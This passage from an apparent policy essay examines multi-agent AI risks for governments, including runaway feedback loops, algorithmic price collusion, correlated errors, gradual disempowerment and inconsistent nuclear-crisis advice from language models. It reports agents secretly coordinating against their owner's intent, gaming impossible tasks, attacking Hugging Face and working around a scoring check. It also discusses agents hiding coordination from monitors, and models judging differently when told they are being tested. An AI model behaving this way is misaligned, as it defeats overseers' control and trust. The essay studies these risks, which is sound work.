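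*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument and describes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Developers still test AI systems mostly in isolation, which can miss all three. Making each agent faithful to its owner would not prevent conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things.

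One of their experiments shows how two AI systems that work well separately can fail together. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule clears the road if everyone follows it, so a driving test of either model alone would have found nothing wrong. When the two shared a road, they failed to make way in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas copies without the special training failed in 2.

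Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that "individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems". They acknowledge that they are trying to anticipate threats that few people have yet observed. Four mechanisms matter most for governments: feedback at machine speed, tacit coordination, correlated error and the gradual transfer of decisions. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

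### Feedback at machine speed

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology textbook. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the listings, worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round therefore raised the price by about 27%, and it reached $24 million.

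If the product of the two multipliers is above one, each price change is bigger than the last, and if it is below one, the changes shrink toward zero. Had the higher-priced seller used 1.001, the product would have been 0.9993 and the price would have fallen slowly. A small change to one rule can therefore turn a stable pair into a runaway one. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so people had weeks to step in, but nobody was watching.

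People were watching American markets on 6 May 2010, but they had only minutes to react. Traders had been nervous all day about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. The firm sold from 2.32 pm to 2.51 pm, and some 250 firms traded in the market that hour, FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported.

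The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This is usually a sensible way to avoid swamping a market, because high volume tends to mean many people want to buy. That afternoon, high-frequency trading firms, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, were buying the contracts and quickly selling them to one another. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. For this loop to sustain itself, each contract the program sold had to set off the trading of about eleven more (1 ÷ 0.09), far more than it would have in a calm market.

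Traders who profit from price gaps between markets spread the fall from futures to shares within minutes. According to Finextra's summary of the official findings, many firms withdrew, leaving so few buyers that some securities traded at absurd prices. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering. Hammond and colleagues put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They cite later studies which found that high-frequency trading worsened the crash but did not cause it.

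An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds at about 2.45 pm, and their price began to recover when trading resumed. Nobody yet knew what had gone wrong. Regulators published their full findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The crash is therefore good evidence both that interacting programs can act faster than people can understand them and that people can stop a process they do not understand if they have built a safeguard beforehand.

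Paul Scharre, a military AI analyst who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war", in which two sides' automated forces escalate before anyone can restrain them. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) compared this danger to flash crashes in financial markets. It noted that regulators curbed those crashes with circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too fast, and that battlefields have none.

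In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre notes that since the 1980s warships have had air defences that can fire by themselves when missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to respond. Forces have seldom used these automatic modes in war, and Patriot air defences were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Scharre expects machine control to spread from such narrow cases to whole fronts, perhaps over several decades, with commanders adjusting general instructions like a coach on the touchline.

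Militaries may accept this even if they dislike it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. If hesitation loses battles, each side has a reason to take humans out of the decision. Scharre reports that American officers still strongly favour human control, partly because they cannot test how their systems will interact with an enemy's. He sees no practical way to impose a limit on the speed of warfare.

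Circuit breakers work well in markets, but they would be harder to use between governments at war. An exchange can stop every trader at the same moment and cancel absurd trades afterwards. After 2010 regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares, though on 24 August 2015 nearly 1,300 separate halts made it harder to work out what many funds were worth. Governments at war have no higher authority that can halt both sides, and losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed. A side that pauses alone may also give the other an opening.

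So the reply holds wherever somebody has authority over all the systems involved. A finance ministry can halt its own agents, and allies can agree on a common stop signal. Hammond and colleagues suggest measures such as forced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, staggered updates and a cap on the number of interacting agents. Between enemies, the nearest equivalents are hotlines and peacetime agreements, which depend on people having time to use them.

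Physics also limits the speed of a flash war. A ship takes days to cross an ocean and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, however quickly a computer orders them to move. Attacks on computer networks have no such delay, so the most likely flash war is an exchange between automated cyber forces. Its worst effect might be to start a slower war. If an agent strayed into an opponent's nuclear warning network, the opponent could mistake the intrusion for preparation for a first strike.

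Anyone who knows the rules can understand each of these loops. The textbook's price, for example, follows from two numbers. A stronger form of the argument is that the dynamics could be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can forecast the outcome, even knowing the rules. Mathematicians have found chaotic behaviour in many models of agents that learn from each other, and in some families of models it becomes the norm as the number of agents rises. But these models are small, abstract games, and Hammond and colleagues know of no chaotic dynamics in today's most advanced AI systems. The evidence that no one could follow the dynamics is still theoretical, and this is a stronger claim than that no one followed them in time.

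### Coordination that nobody asked for

Agents can also coordinate without being told to. Economists have studied this mostly in pricing, because they can calculate the prices that competition would produce and compare them with the prices the agents set.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices against each other over many rounds. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, keeps a running score of how well each one works in each situation, and gradually favours the best. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Without being programmed to, they also learned to punish undercutting: when one cut its price, the other cut its own for several rounds and then gradually raised it again, which made the original cut unprofitable. Sceptics replied that no real firm would use such a program, because it needs long and costly training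 and competitors can easily exploit it.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms an already trained language model and told it, in everyday words, to maximise the firm's long-term profit. After each round, each model received both firms' prices and the quantity its own firm had sold. The instructions did not mention collusion or price wars, or reveal that the competitor was a machine. The two models could not exchange messages.

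Prices rose quickly and consistently above the competitive level. The result held despite random noise, differences between the firms and the use of different models. In the August 2026 version of the study, it also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the outcome considerably. One version repeated that the firm cared about long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. Both produced high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist would have earned.

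Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason and found that the models that charged the most also wrote more about avoiding price wars before choosing a price. To test whether this text influenced the price, the researchers rewound a session, replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The model set substantially higher prices than it had without the passage. This doesn't settle how far such written reasoning can be trusted in general, but here it helped people trace a dynamic that nobody had designed.

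In a related experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market between them. There is also some evidence from real markets. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing software from 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that margins at stations with local competitors rose by 9% after adoption. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so the figures are less certain than a laboratory result. Still, an inspector who studied only one station's software would have missed the effect.

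The implications for governments are not obvious. Fear of retaliation harms customers when it leads firms to avoid price wars, but most people are glad when it deters states from going to war. If AI agents are good at avoiding fights that would hurt both sides, that might even count in their favour.

AI agents do not reliably cooperate, though. In one test that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits. Even the best kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In another, populations of models played a repeated game in which helping others required a sacrifice but left everyone better off in the end. Cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90% among copies of Anthropic's Claude, began near 70% and declined among copies of GPT-4, and often fell below 60% among copies of Google's Gemini. These models are now old, and their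 successors may behave differently. But a government could not have predicted the result from the rules of the game or the models' similar abilities, and would have had to run that particular group together to find out.

Coordination is most clearly harmful when one AI system is supposed to check another. Gooen wants restricted AI systems to monitor officials and approve sensitive actions, and officials will increasingly use AI systems themselves. The monitoring system is useful only if it does not coordinate with the system it monitors. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents might hide their coordination in messages that look harmless, so an overseer who read every message could still miss it.

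In July 2026 a large group of agents coordinated against their owner's wishes, in messages that people could read. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in under a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models.

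The agents had not planned any of this. Some had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within a few hours of the board's first message, more than 50 agents had joined and divided up the work. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others passed tasks further down, and the group developed its own signals for stopping or vetoing a step. Some agents risked their own scores to run trials because the results would help the rest. METR concluded that the attack mainly served to find out how the automated scoring worked. Part of the effort went into getting round a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not put in place.

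Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credit to reconstruct what had happened. With more than 1,000 very long records to read, they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the communication was missing from their data, and they could not explain why so many runs of the agents they were studying stopped at about the same time on 12 July. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

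The agents were not advising a government, and they shared a goal, which agents working for rival states would not. Several conditions were also unusual, including the impossible tasks and a test that rewarded breaking into things. Even so, the incident shows that an owner's intention to keep agents separate does not guarantee that they will stay separate. It does not show that no one can follow what agents do, since people reconstructed most of what happened. They could do so because the agents wrote in words and a single company held the records and could invite outsiders to read them. After a clash between two governments' agents, each side would have half the records and a strong reason to keep them secret.

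### When everyone makes the same mistake

AI agents can fail together without interacting if they share a flaw. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, and they train them on overlapping text. Hammond and colleagues expect many apparently different agents to run on a small number of similar models. This would make correlated errors, in which several decision-makers make the same mistake at the same time, more common.

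Suppose two governments each misread a crisis 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both will misread the same crisis 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), and at least one will misread it 1.99% of the time (1 − 0.99²). Now suppose both rely on a single model that is also wrong about 1% of crises, and whose errors always mislead both governments. The chance that both are wrong is then 1%, and so is the chance that at least one is wrong. Sharing the model makes joint error a hundred times more likely, but roughly halves the chance of any error.

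Real systems would probably fall between these extremes. Two governments might use different models trained on similar text, or give the same model different secret intelligence. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 1.98% | 1.99% |
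| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.78% | 1.89% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 0.99% | 1.50% |
| 1 (always together) | 1.00% | 0% | 1.00% |

If two systems' errors have even a weak correlation of 0.1, both systems are about eleven times more likely to err together than if their errors were independent, while the chance that at least one errs barely falls. Two governments could use different suppliers and still face most of this risk if the suppliers trained their systems on the same material.

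Greater correlation replaces every two crises in which one government is mistaken with one crisis in which both are. This increases the expected harm if a joint mistake is more than twice as harmful as a lone one, and reduces it if less than twice as harmful. The twofold threshold does not depend on the 1% error rate.

In a nuclear crisis, an error that both governments share is probably more dangerous than an error only one of them makes. If only Washington wrongly believes that an attack is coming, Moscow can still reassure it, hold back, or give it time to notice the mistake. If both governments wrongly expect an attack, each will see the other's preparations as proof. But the direction of the error matters, because two governments that both underestimate how angry the other is may get through a crisis unharmed. In economic policy, ten central banks that all misjudge inflation in the same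 way could cause a world recession, whereas a single bank's mistake would mostly hurt its own country.

Hammond and colleagues recommend using different models as a remedy, but their own driving experiment shows a drawback. Drivers trained on different conventions usually blocked the ambulance, while identical, unspecialised drivers usually made way for it. A shared model can give two governments a common understanding of what a signal means. Some decision theorists also argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Two governments with the same adviser might then avoid a war that they would have fought with different advisers. No one has shown that advisers working for hostile states would reason this way, or that leaders would believe them if they did.

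Mistakes can also spread between different models through the text they are given. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. The styles included humour and writing for teenagers, so an embassy's reports should stay more accurate. But an assessment that reaches a president may have passed through several AI summaries. If two governments' systems also draw on the same distorted public reports, their errors will be correlated even though they use different models.

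### Decisions that people cannot take back

Governments could also lose control without a crash or a crisis. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do or an AI system plotting to take over.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers who are also customers. In the United States, wages and other pay have long made up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, institutions need people less. A state that taxes AI companies' profits instead of its citizens' wages has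 less reason to care what its citizens think.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive each step, because companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to companies that give AI more authority. Economic and political pressures then reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence the laws that might have stopped them. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes each transfer of authority harder to undo. The researchers say the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

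Applied to government, the argument is roughly that a ministry would let agents make routine decisions because they are quicker and make fewer mistakes, and would not replace the officials who retire. After some years, nobody on the staff could do the work or judge whether the agents do it well. A ministry that hands over a tenth of its remaining decisions each year will have handed over more than half after seven years, though no single year looked different from the one before. US Army Cyber Command already gives its agents more freedom as they prove reliable, and the process is hard to resist because this is good management by any ordinary standard.

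*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, so nothing like the flash crash would mark the moment of failure. Growth and public services might even improve as people lost control. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute version, people can no longer secure basic needs such as land and energy, because AI systems outbid them.

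This is the most speculative of the four mechanisms. Nothing comparable to the pricing experiments supports it, and it depends on AI becoming better than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. The competitive argument also fits companies better than states, because a company that falls behind goes bankrupt, while governments have survived for centuries with inefficient ministries. Voters can forbid a use of AI even if it would save money, and Irish departments already forbid staff to use AI to generate answers to members of parliament.

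Military competition is the exception, because a state that falls behind can lose territory or its independence. Like Scharre's, the argument is therefore strongest in this area. In civilian government, it works better as a narrower warning about losing the staff and skills a government would need to switch off an AI system and carry on without it.

### Crises without machines, and machines that only advise

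Crises also spiral without computers. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July 1914, and by 4 August most of Europe's great powers were at war. Each army had a detailed mobilisation plan and feared that the enemy would finish mobilising first. The German emperor and the Russian tsar exchanged personal telegrams as late as 1 August, but both men's generals said they could not change the plans at short notice.

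This reply defeats any argument that compares AI with calm statesmen. People have produced terrible feedback loops without AI, so the fair question is whether AI would produce more of them or worse ones. Wargames between language models offer some direct evidence on that. But critics can also cite 1914 in their favour, because the mobilisation plans worked much like interacting programs. Each plan made sense from its own army's point of view, but the combination was very dangerous.

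The reply is weakest on speed. On the first day of the Cuban Missile Crisis Kennedy leaned towards an air strike, but he had time to change his mind and announced the blockade six days later, although a slow pace had not prevented war in Europe in 1914. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that adding a lot of autonomy to a crisis like Cuba would make it more brittle. A commander can tell a captain to defend his ship but not start a war, and trust him to work out what that means. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

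Gooen's defenders can reply more directly that an AI that only gives advice cannot form such a loop. The textbook programs changed prices by themselves, and the selling program placed its own orders. If a person decides every step, the machines never react to each other directly. AI could even slow a crisis down. Scharre accepts that better automated warning might give leaders more time to judge a missile alarm, which they now have only a few minutes to do. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former American official, says AI should run throughout the nuclear warning and command network because it will greatly improve detection, but the decision to launch must stay with the president.

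The answer holds when leaders have time to think and regularly depart from the AI's advice, but it gradually fails as they follow that advice more closely. Suppose that each time one side makes a hostile move, the other side's AI recommends a response 20% stronger, while the leader alone would choose one 30% weaker. If the leader gives the advice a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the actual response is 0.7 + 0.5*w* times the move that provoked it. If both sides behave this way and *w* is 0.5, each response is 0.95 times the last, and after ten responses the hostility has fallen by about 40%. If *w* is 0.8, each response is 1.1 times the last, and after ten the hostility has grown to about two and a half times its original level. The conflict escalates whenever *w* is above 0.6, even though a person approves every step. Deadlines that leave staff no time to question a recommendation increase the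 weight it gets.

The same calculation supports Gooen if the leaders are hot-headed and the advisers recommend restraint. In that case, giving their advice any weight above 0.4 calms the crisis. A government can also protect itself without its opponent's help, because the outcome depends on the product of the two sides' responses. If one side always answers a move with something half as strong, the other would have to answer with more than twice what it received to keep the crisis growing. However, an opponent who works this out may push harder, expecting a weak reply.

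## Whether AI advice is consistent

Gooen's argument depends on an AI adviser giving the same recommendation whenever the relevant facts are the same. Researchers check this by asking a model the same question several times, and by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the language of the question. On questions about war, today's models often fail both checks, though some are much more consistent than others.

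### Five answers to the same question

The largest test comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues had two specialists in international relations write 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation, including one in which an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The model has to recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In the other 75, the model advises on whether a state should cooperate on arms control, intervene against another country's nuclear programme, or build nuclear weapons.

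Varying the countries in the scenarios and adding sentences that raise the pressure produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The questions have no agreed right answers, so the results describe what models tend to recommend and how consistently.

All five answers matched on 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of escalation prompts, and the last two are shares of answers.

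| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 9.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 15.1% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 22.9% | 1.0% |
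| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 20.3% | 0.8% |

Requiring all five answers to match is a demanding standard. A model that picked among the five options at random would meet it once in 625 prompts, and one that gave its most common answer 84.5% of the time would meet it on about 43% of prompts (0.845⁵). At least four of the five runs agreed on 67% of prompts, but that figure would have been about 83% if the 84.5% rate had applied to every prompt. The models' answers must therefore have been very consistent on some prompts and close to evenly split on others.

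The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates some of the disagreement. When a sample of prompts also offered "None of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A model that would recommend talks backed by a threat may pick "no escalation" in one run and "threat of conventional force" in the next without changing its advice much. The format can't explain the 24% of prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, because a nuclear threat is clearly a different policy from the non-nuclear options.

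Agreement also depends on the subject. All five runs matched on 65% of the arms-control prompts and 63% of those about intervening against another state's programme. They matched on 99% of the prompts about whether a state should build nuclear weapons, because the models almost always recommended against it. A ministry that tested its AI adviser only on that last question would overestimate the adviser's consistency.

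The more consistent models were not necessarily more restrained either. Gemini was by far the most consistent on escalation, so a government choosing on consistency alone would pick it, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. It also recommended no escalation most often. Claude never recommended nuclear use in 29,580 escalation answers, but its five runs matched on fewer than half the prompts. GLM and DeepSeek were the least consistent and made the most nuclear threats. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78% came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so much of its apparent aggression was inconsistency between runs.

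Newer models may not be much more consistent than older ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years on agent tasks, none of which was a military crisis. One of their measures of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds in 80% scores 0.36. Accuracy rose over the two years, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with resistance to small disturbances and well-judged confidence, improved only slightly.

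Some evidence suggests that AI advice can be consistent. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models on repeated decisions about flying a drone, treating patients and investing money. Most models' answers clustered tightly when the conditions stayed the same, though Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max were exceptions. Models may be more consistent when weighing a defined risk than when choosing a policy in a crisis, where several options are defensible.

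### How much of the scatter is a setting

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors likelier candidates. If *p* is a candidate's probability at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. For example, two candidates with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of 94% and 6% at 0.5. At 0.2, the less likely one is drawn about once in a thousand times. At zero, the model always picks the likelier one.

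A recommendation contains many such draws, and the benchmark had models write their reasoning before their answer, so one unusual word early on could lead to a different conclusion. The benchmark used a temperature of 1, so part of the variation in its results comes from a setting that an official could, in principle, lower.

An older experiment gives some idea of how much this would help. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models of that period to advise an American president, in their own words, during a crisis with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to each prompt and used software to score how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. They calibrated the scale by altering ordinary texts. Replacing words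 with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They counted scores of 0.25 or higher as differences in substance.

At a temperature of 1, every model's answers differed by more than rewording could explain. One pair of GPT-4 answers had a high inconsistency score of 0.73. The first advised pulling back a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, while the second called for $200 million of automated defences and permission to use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. Both recommended going to the United Nations, so answers with a high score can still partly agree.

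Lowering the temperature made the answers steadily more consistent, but at 0.2 the OpenAI models still gave answers that differed in substance. The researchers then set the temperature to zero and asked the same question in 20 different wordings. The answers varied about as much as they had at 0.2, or less for GPT-4, and much less than at 1. So temperature controlled a large part of the inconsistency in these models, but ordinary differences in phrasing would have brought some of it back.

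The order in which options are listed also makes a model's answers vary. Jensen and colleagues reshuffled the options on every run, so if order influenced a model, its answers would have varied even at zero temperature. On escalation questions, each position drew between 16.5% and 22.7% of a model's answers, compared with the 20% expected if position made no difference. On arms control questions, which have only two options, Llama picked the second option 65% of the time. Officials can remove this variation by keeping the order fixed, but the answers will still carry whatever bias that order produces.

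Developers are also removing the temperature setting. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation of a web software framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards return an error when a user tries to set it. Gemini ignores the user's value without returning an error. Anthropic still let users set the temperature of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the setting's removal among the changes in the next generation. A government that wants to control the setting may have to run an open model on its own computers. The differences in the table could also partly reflect settings inside each company's service that outsiders can't see.

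### One added sentence, or another language

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal random variation in its answers, but not whether they depend on irrelevant details. A model can give the same answer every time, then consistently give a different one when an irrelevant detail changes.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that adding one sentence to a prompt made models much less willing to start a war. He asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 versions of the decision, which combined high or low chances of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence contains no information about the war, but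 average willingness was 7.3 with it and 20.7 without it, and all 20 models were less willing when it was included.

The reasons behind the scores also appeared to change. The chance of success had the largest effect on the judgements of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, and there was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilians. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model across identical runs of the nuclear benchmark's escalation prompts, yet it moved further than any other when the introduction changed, from 26.8 to almost zero.

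Language can matter as much. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a strategy game. Alpha had nuclear weapons ready to launch, its rival could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

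When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning and did not need to launch, it did so in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In the same winning position, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French. Claude could also be more likely to launch in a language other than English. When the sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but did so in 30% of the Portuguese runs.

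Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language in which he told Claude Sonnet to reason, using the winning position.

| Prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launch | 37% launch |
| Japanese | 80% launch | 7% launch |

The language of the reasoning accounted for most of the difference. Without an instruction about reasoning, the English prompt had produced launches in only 40% of runs. Telling the model to think in English, when it was already answering in English, more than doubled that rate, to the top left figure.

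These numbers warrant caution because Claude Opus translated the prompts and a board game with a harmless opponent is unlike a real crisis. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so language seems to matter only for models that are less prone to launching. Still, two allied governments could buy the same model, describe the same crisis in their own languages and receive different advice. Jensen and colleagues could not have detected this effect because they ran their whole benchmark in English.

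Their own variations are harder to judge because they changed things that may be relevant. The most important was the country receiving the advice. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 31% of escalation answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan, 17% for Russia and France, 14% for Britain, 12% for China, 11% for India and Israel, and just under 10% for the United States. GLM chose a nuclear option in 55% of its answers for North Korea and under 13% for the United States. Every model chose nuclear options most often for North Korea except Claude, which chose them most often for Pakistan.

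Countries have different doctrines, and a good adviser should know them. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and some of the models' answers cited that promise. But the scenarios were identical except for the country. If models have learned from what people write about North Korea, they may give a North Korean official the aggressive advice that outsiders expect his government to follow. The study can't show whether this is the cause. Whatever the cause, the country effect is systematic rather than random, so a rival with access to the same model could learn to anticipate it.

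Extra sentences about the danger had less influence. One version of each escalation scenario added that the situation threatened the state's survival and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no statistically significant change for the other five models. When the sentences mentioned a smaller, tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly, by 5.4 points. A threat to national survival is a fair reason to change a recommendation, much more so than some people favouring a nuclear strike, but the two always appeared together, so their effects cannot be separated.

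### Taking the majority of several answers

An obvious remedy for scatter is to ask the question several times and follow the majority. If the model picks a nuclear threat with probability *p* in each independent run, a majority of five runs picks it with probability

**10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵**

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five votes for the threat.

| Single runs that pick a nuclear threat | Majority of 5 picks it | Majority of 25 picks it |
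|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.96% |

Taking a majority vote across runs makes the model's more frequent choice even more frequent. A model that makes the threat in 20% of runs will rarely make it after a vote, which is what a cautious official would want. But a model that makes it in 60% of runs will make it more often after a vote. Voting therefore reduces the noise discussed earlier while strengthening the bias.

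Majority voting also helps least when single answers vary most. If each answer has a 20% chance of being a nuclear threat, two single answers match 68% of the time and two majority verdicts match 89% of the time. If the chance is 60%, voting raises the match only from 52% to 57%. Asking 25 times does better, but the vote then makes a slight preference look like a firm recommendation.

When a model's repeated answers are put to a vote and there are more than two options, the result can depend on how the answers are grouped. Across all the escalation scenarios, GLM recommended no escalation in 32% of its answers, a conventional threat in 28%, conventional force in 16%, a nuclear threat in 22% and nuclear use in 1%. If those were the odds on a single prompt, "no escalation" would usually win a vote among the five options. But 68% of the answers recommended some form of escalation, so a vote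 on whether to escalate at all would usually favor escalation. The official who chooses the grouping could therefore decide the outcome without changing the model.

Voting can even widen the differences between users. In Touchent's level scenario, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones, a gap of 76 percentage points. If two governments each took the majority recommendation from five runs, the English-speaking one would be advised to launch 99.7% of the time and the Japanese-speaking one about 4% of the time, a gap of 96 points. Each government would get nearly the same advice every time, so neither would have reason to suspect that the advice depended on the language it used.

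A better procedure would vary the wording, the language and the order of the options between runs, and show the decision-maker all the answers. If the answers split three to two, a president can then see that the model's advice is inconsistent before acting on it. A president who is given only the majority answer would not know about the split.

The effect of voting on rare, extreme answers depends on how they are spread across prompts. Gemini recommended nuclear use in 1.9% of its escalation answers. If it had a small chance of doing so on every prompt, a majority vote of five answers would remove these recommendations almost completely. If it did so nearly every time in a few scenarios, voting would leave the recommendations in place and make them look more authoritative. Jensen and colleagues have released all the answers, so a government considering the model could check how the nuclear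 recommendations are spread.

### No matching figure for leaders

None of this shows that AI advice is less consistent than a leader's own judgement. The judges in *Noise* rarely all agreed on whether a defendant should go to prison, but that result can't be compared directly with the 43% figure for agreement between runs. The judges were different people, so their disagreement corresponds to the differences between models. Agreement between runs corresponds to one judge deciding the same case several times. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the judges' choice was between prison and no prison, while the models had five possible responses to an attack.

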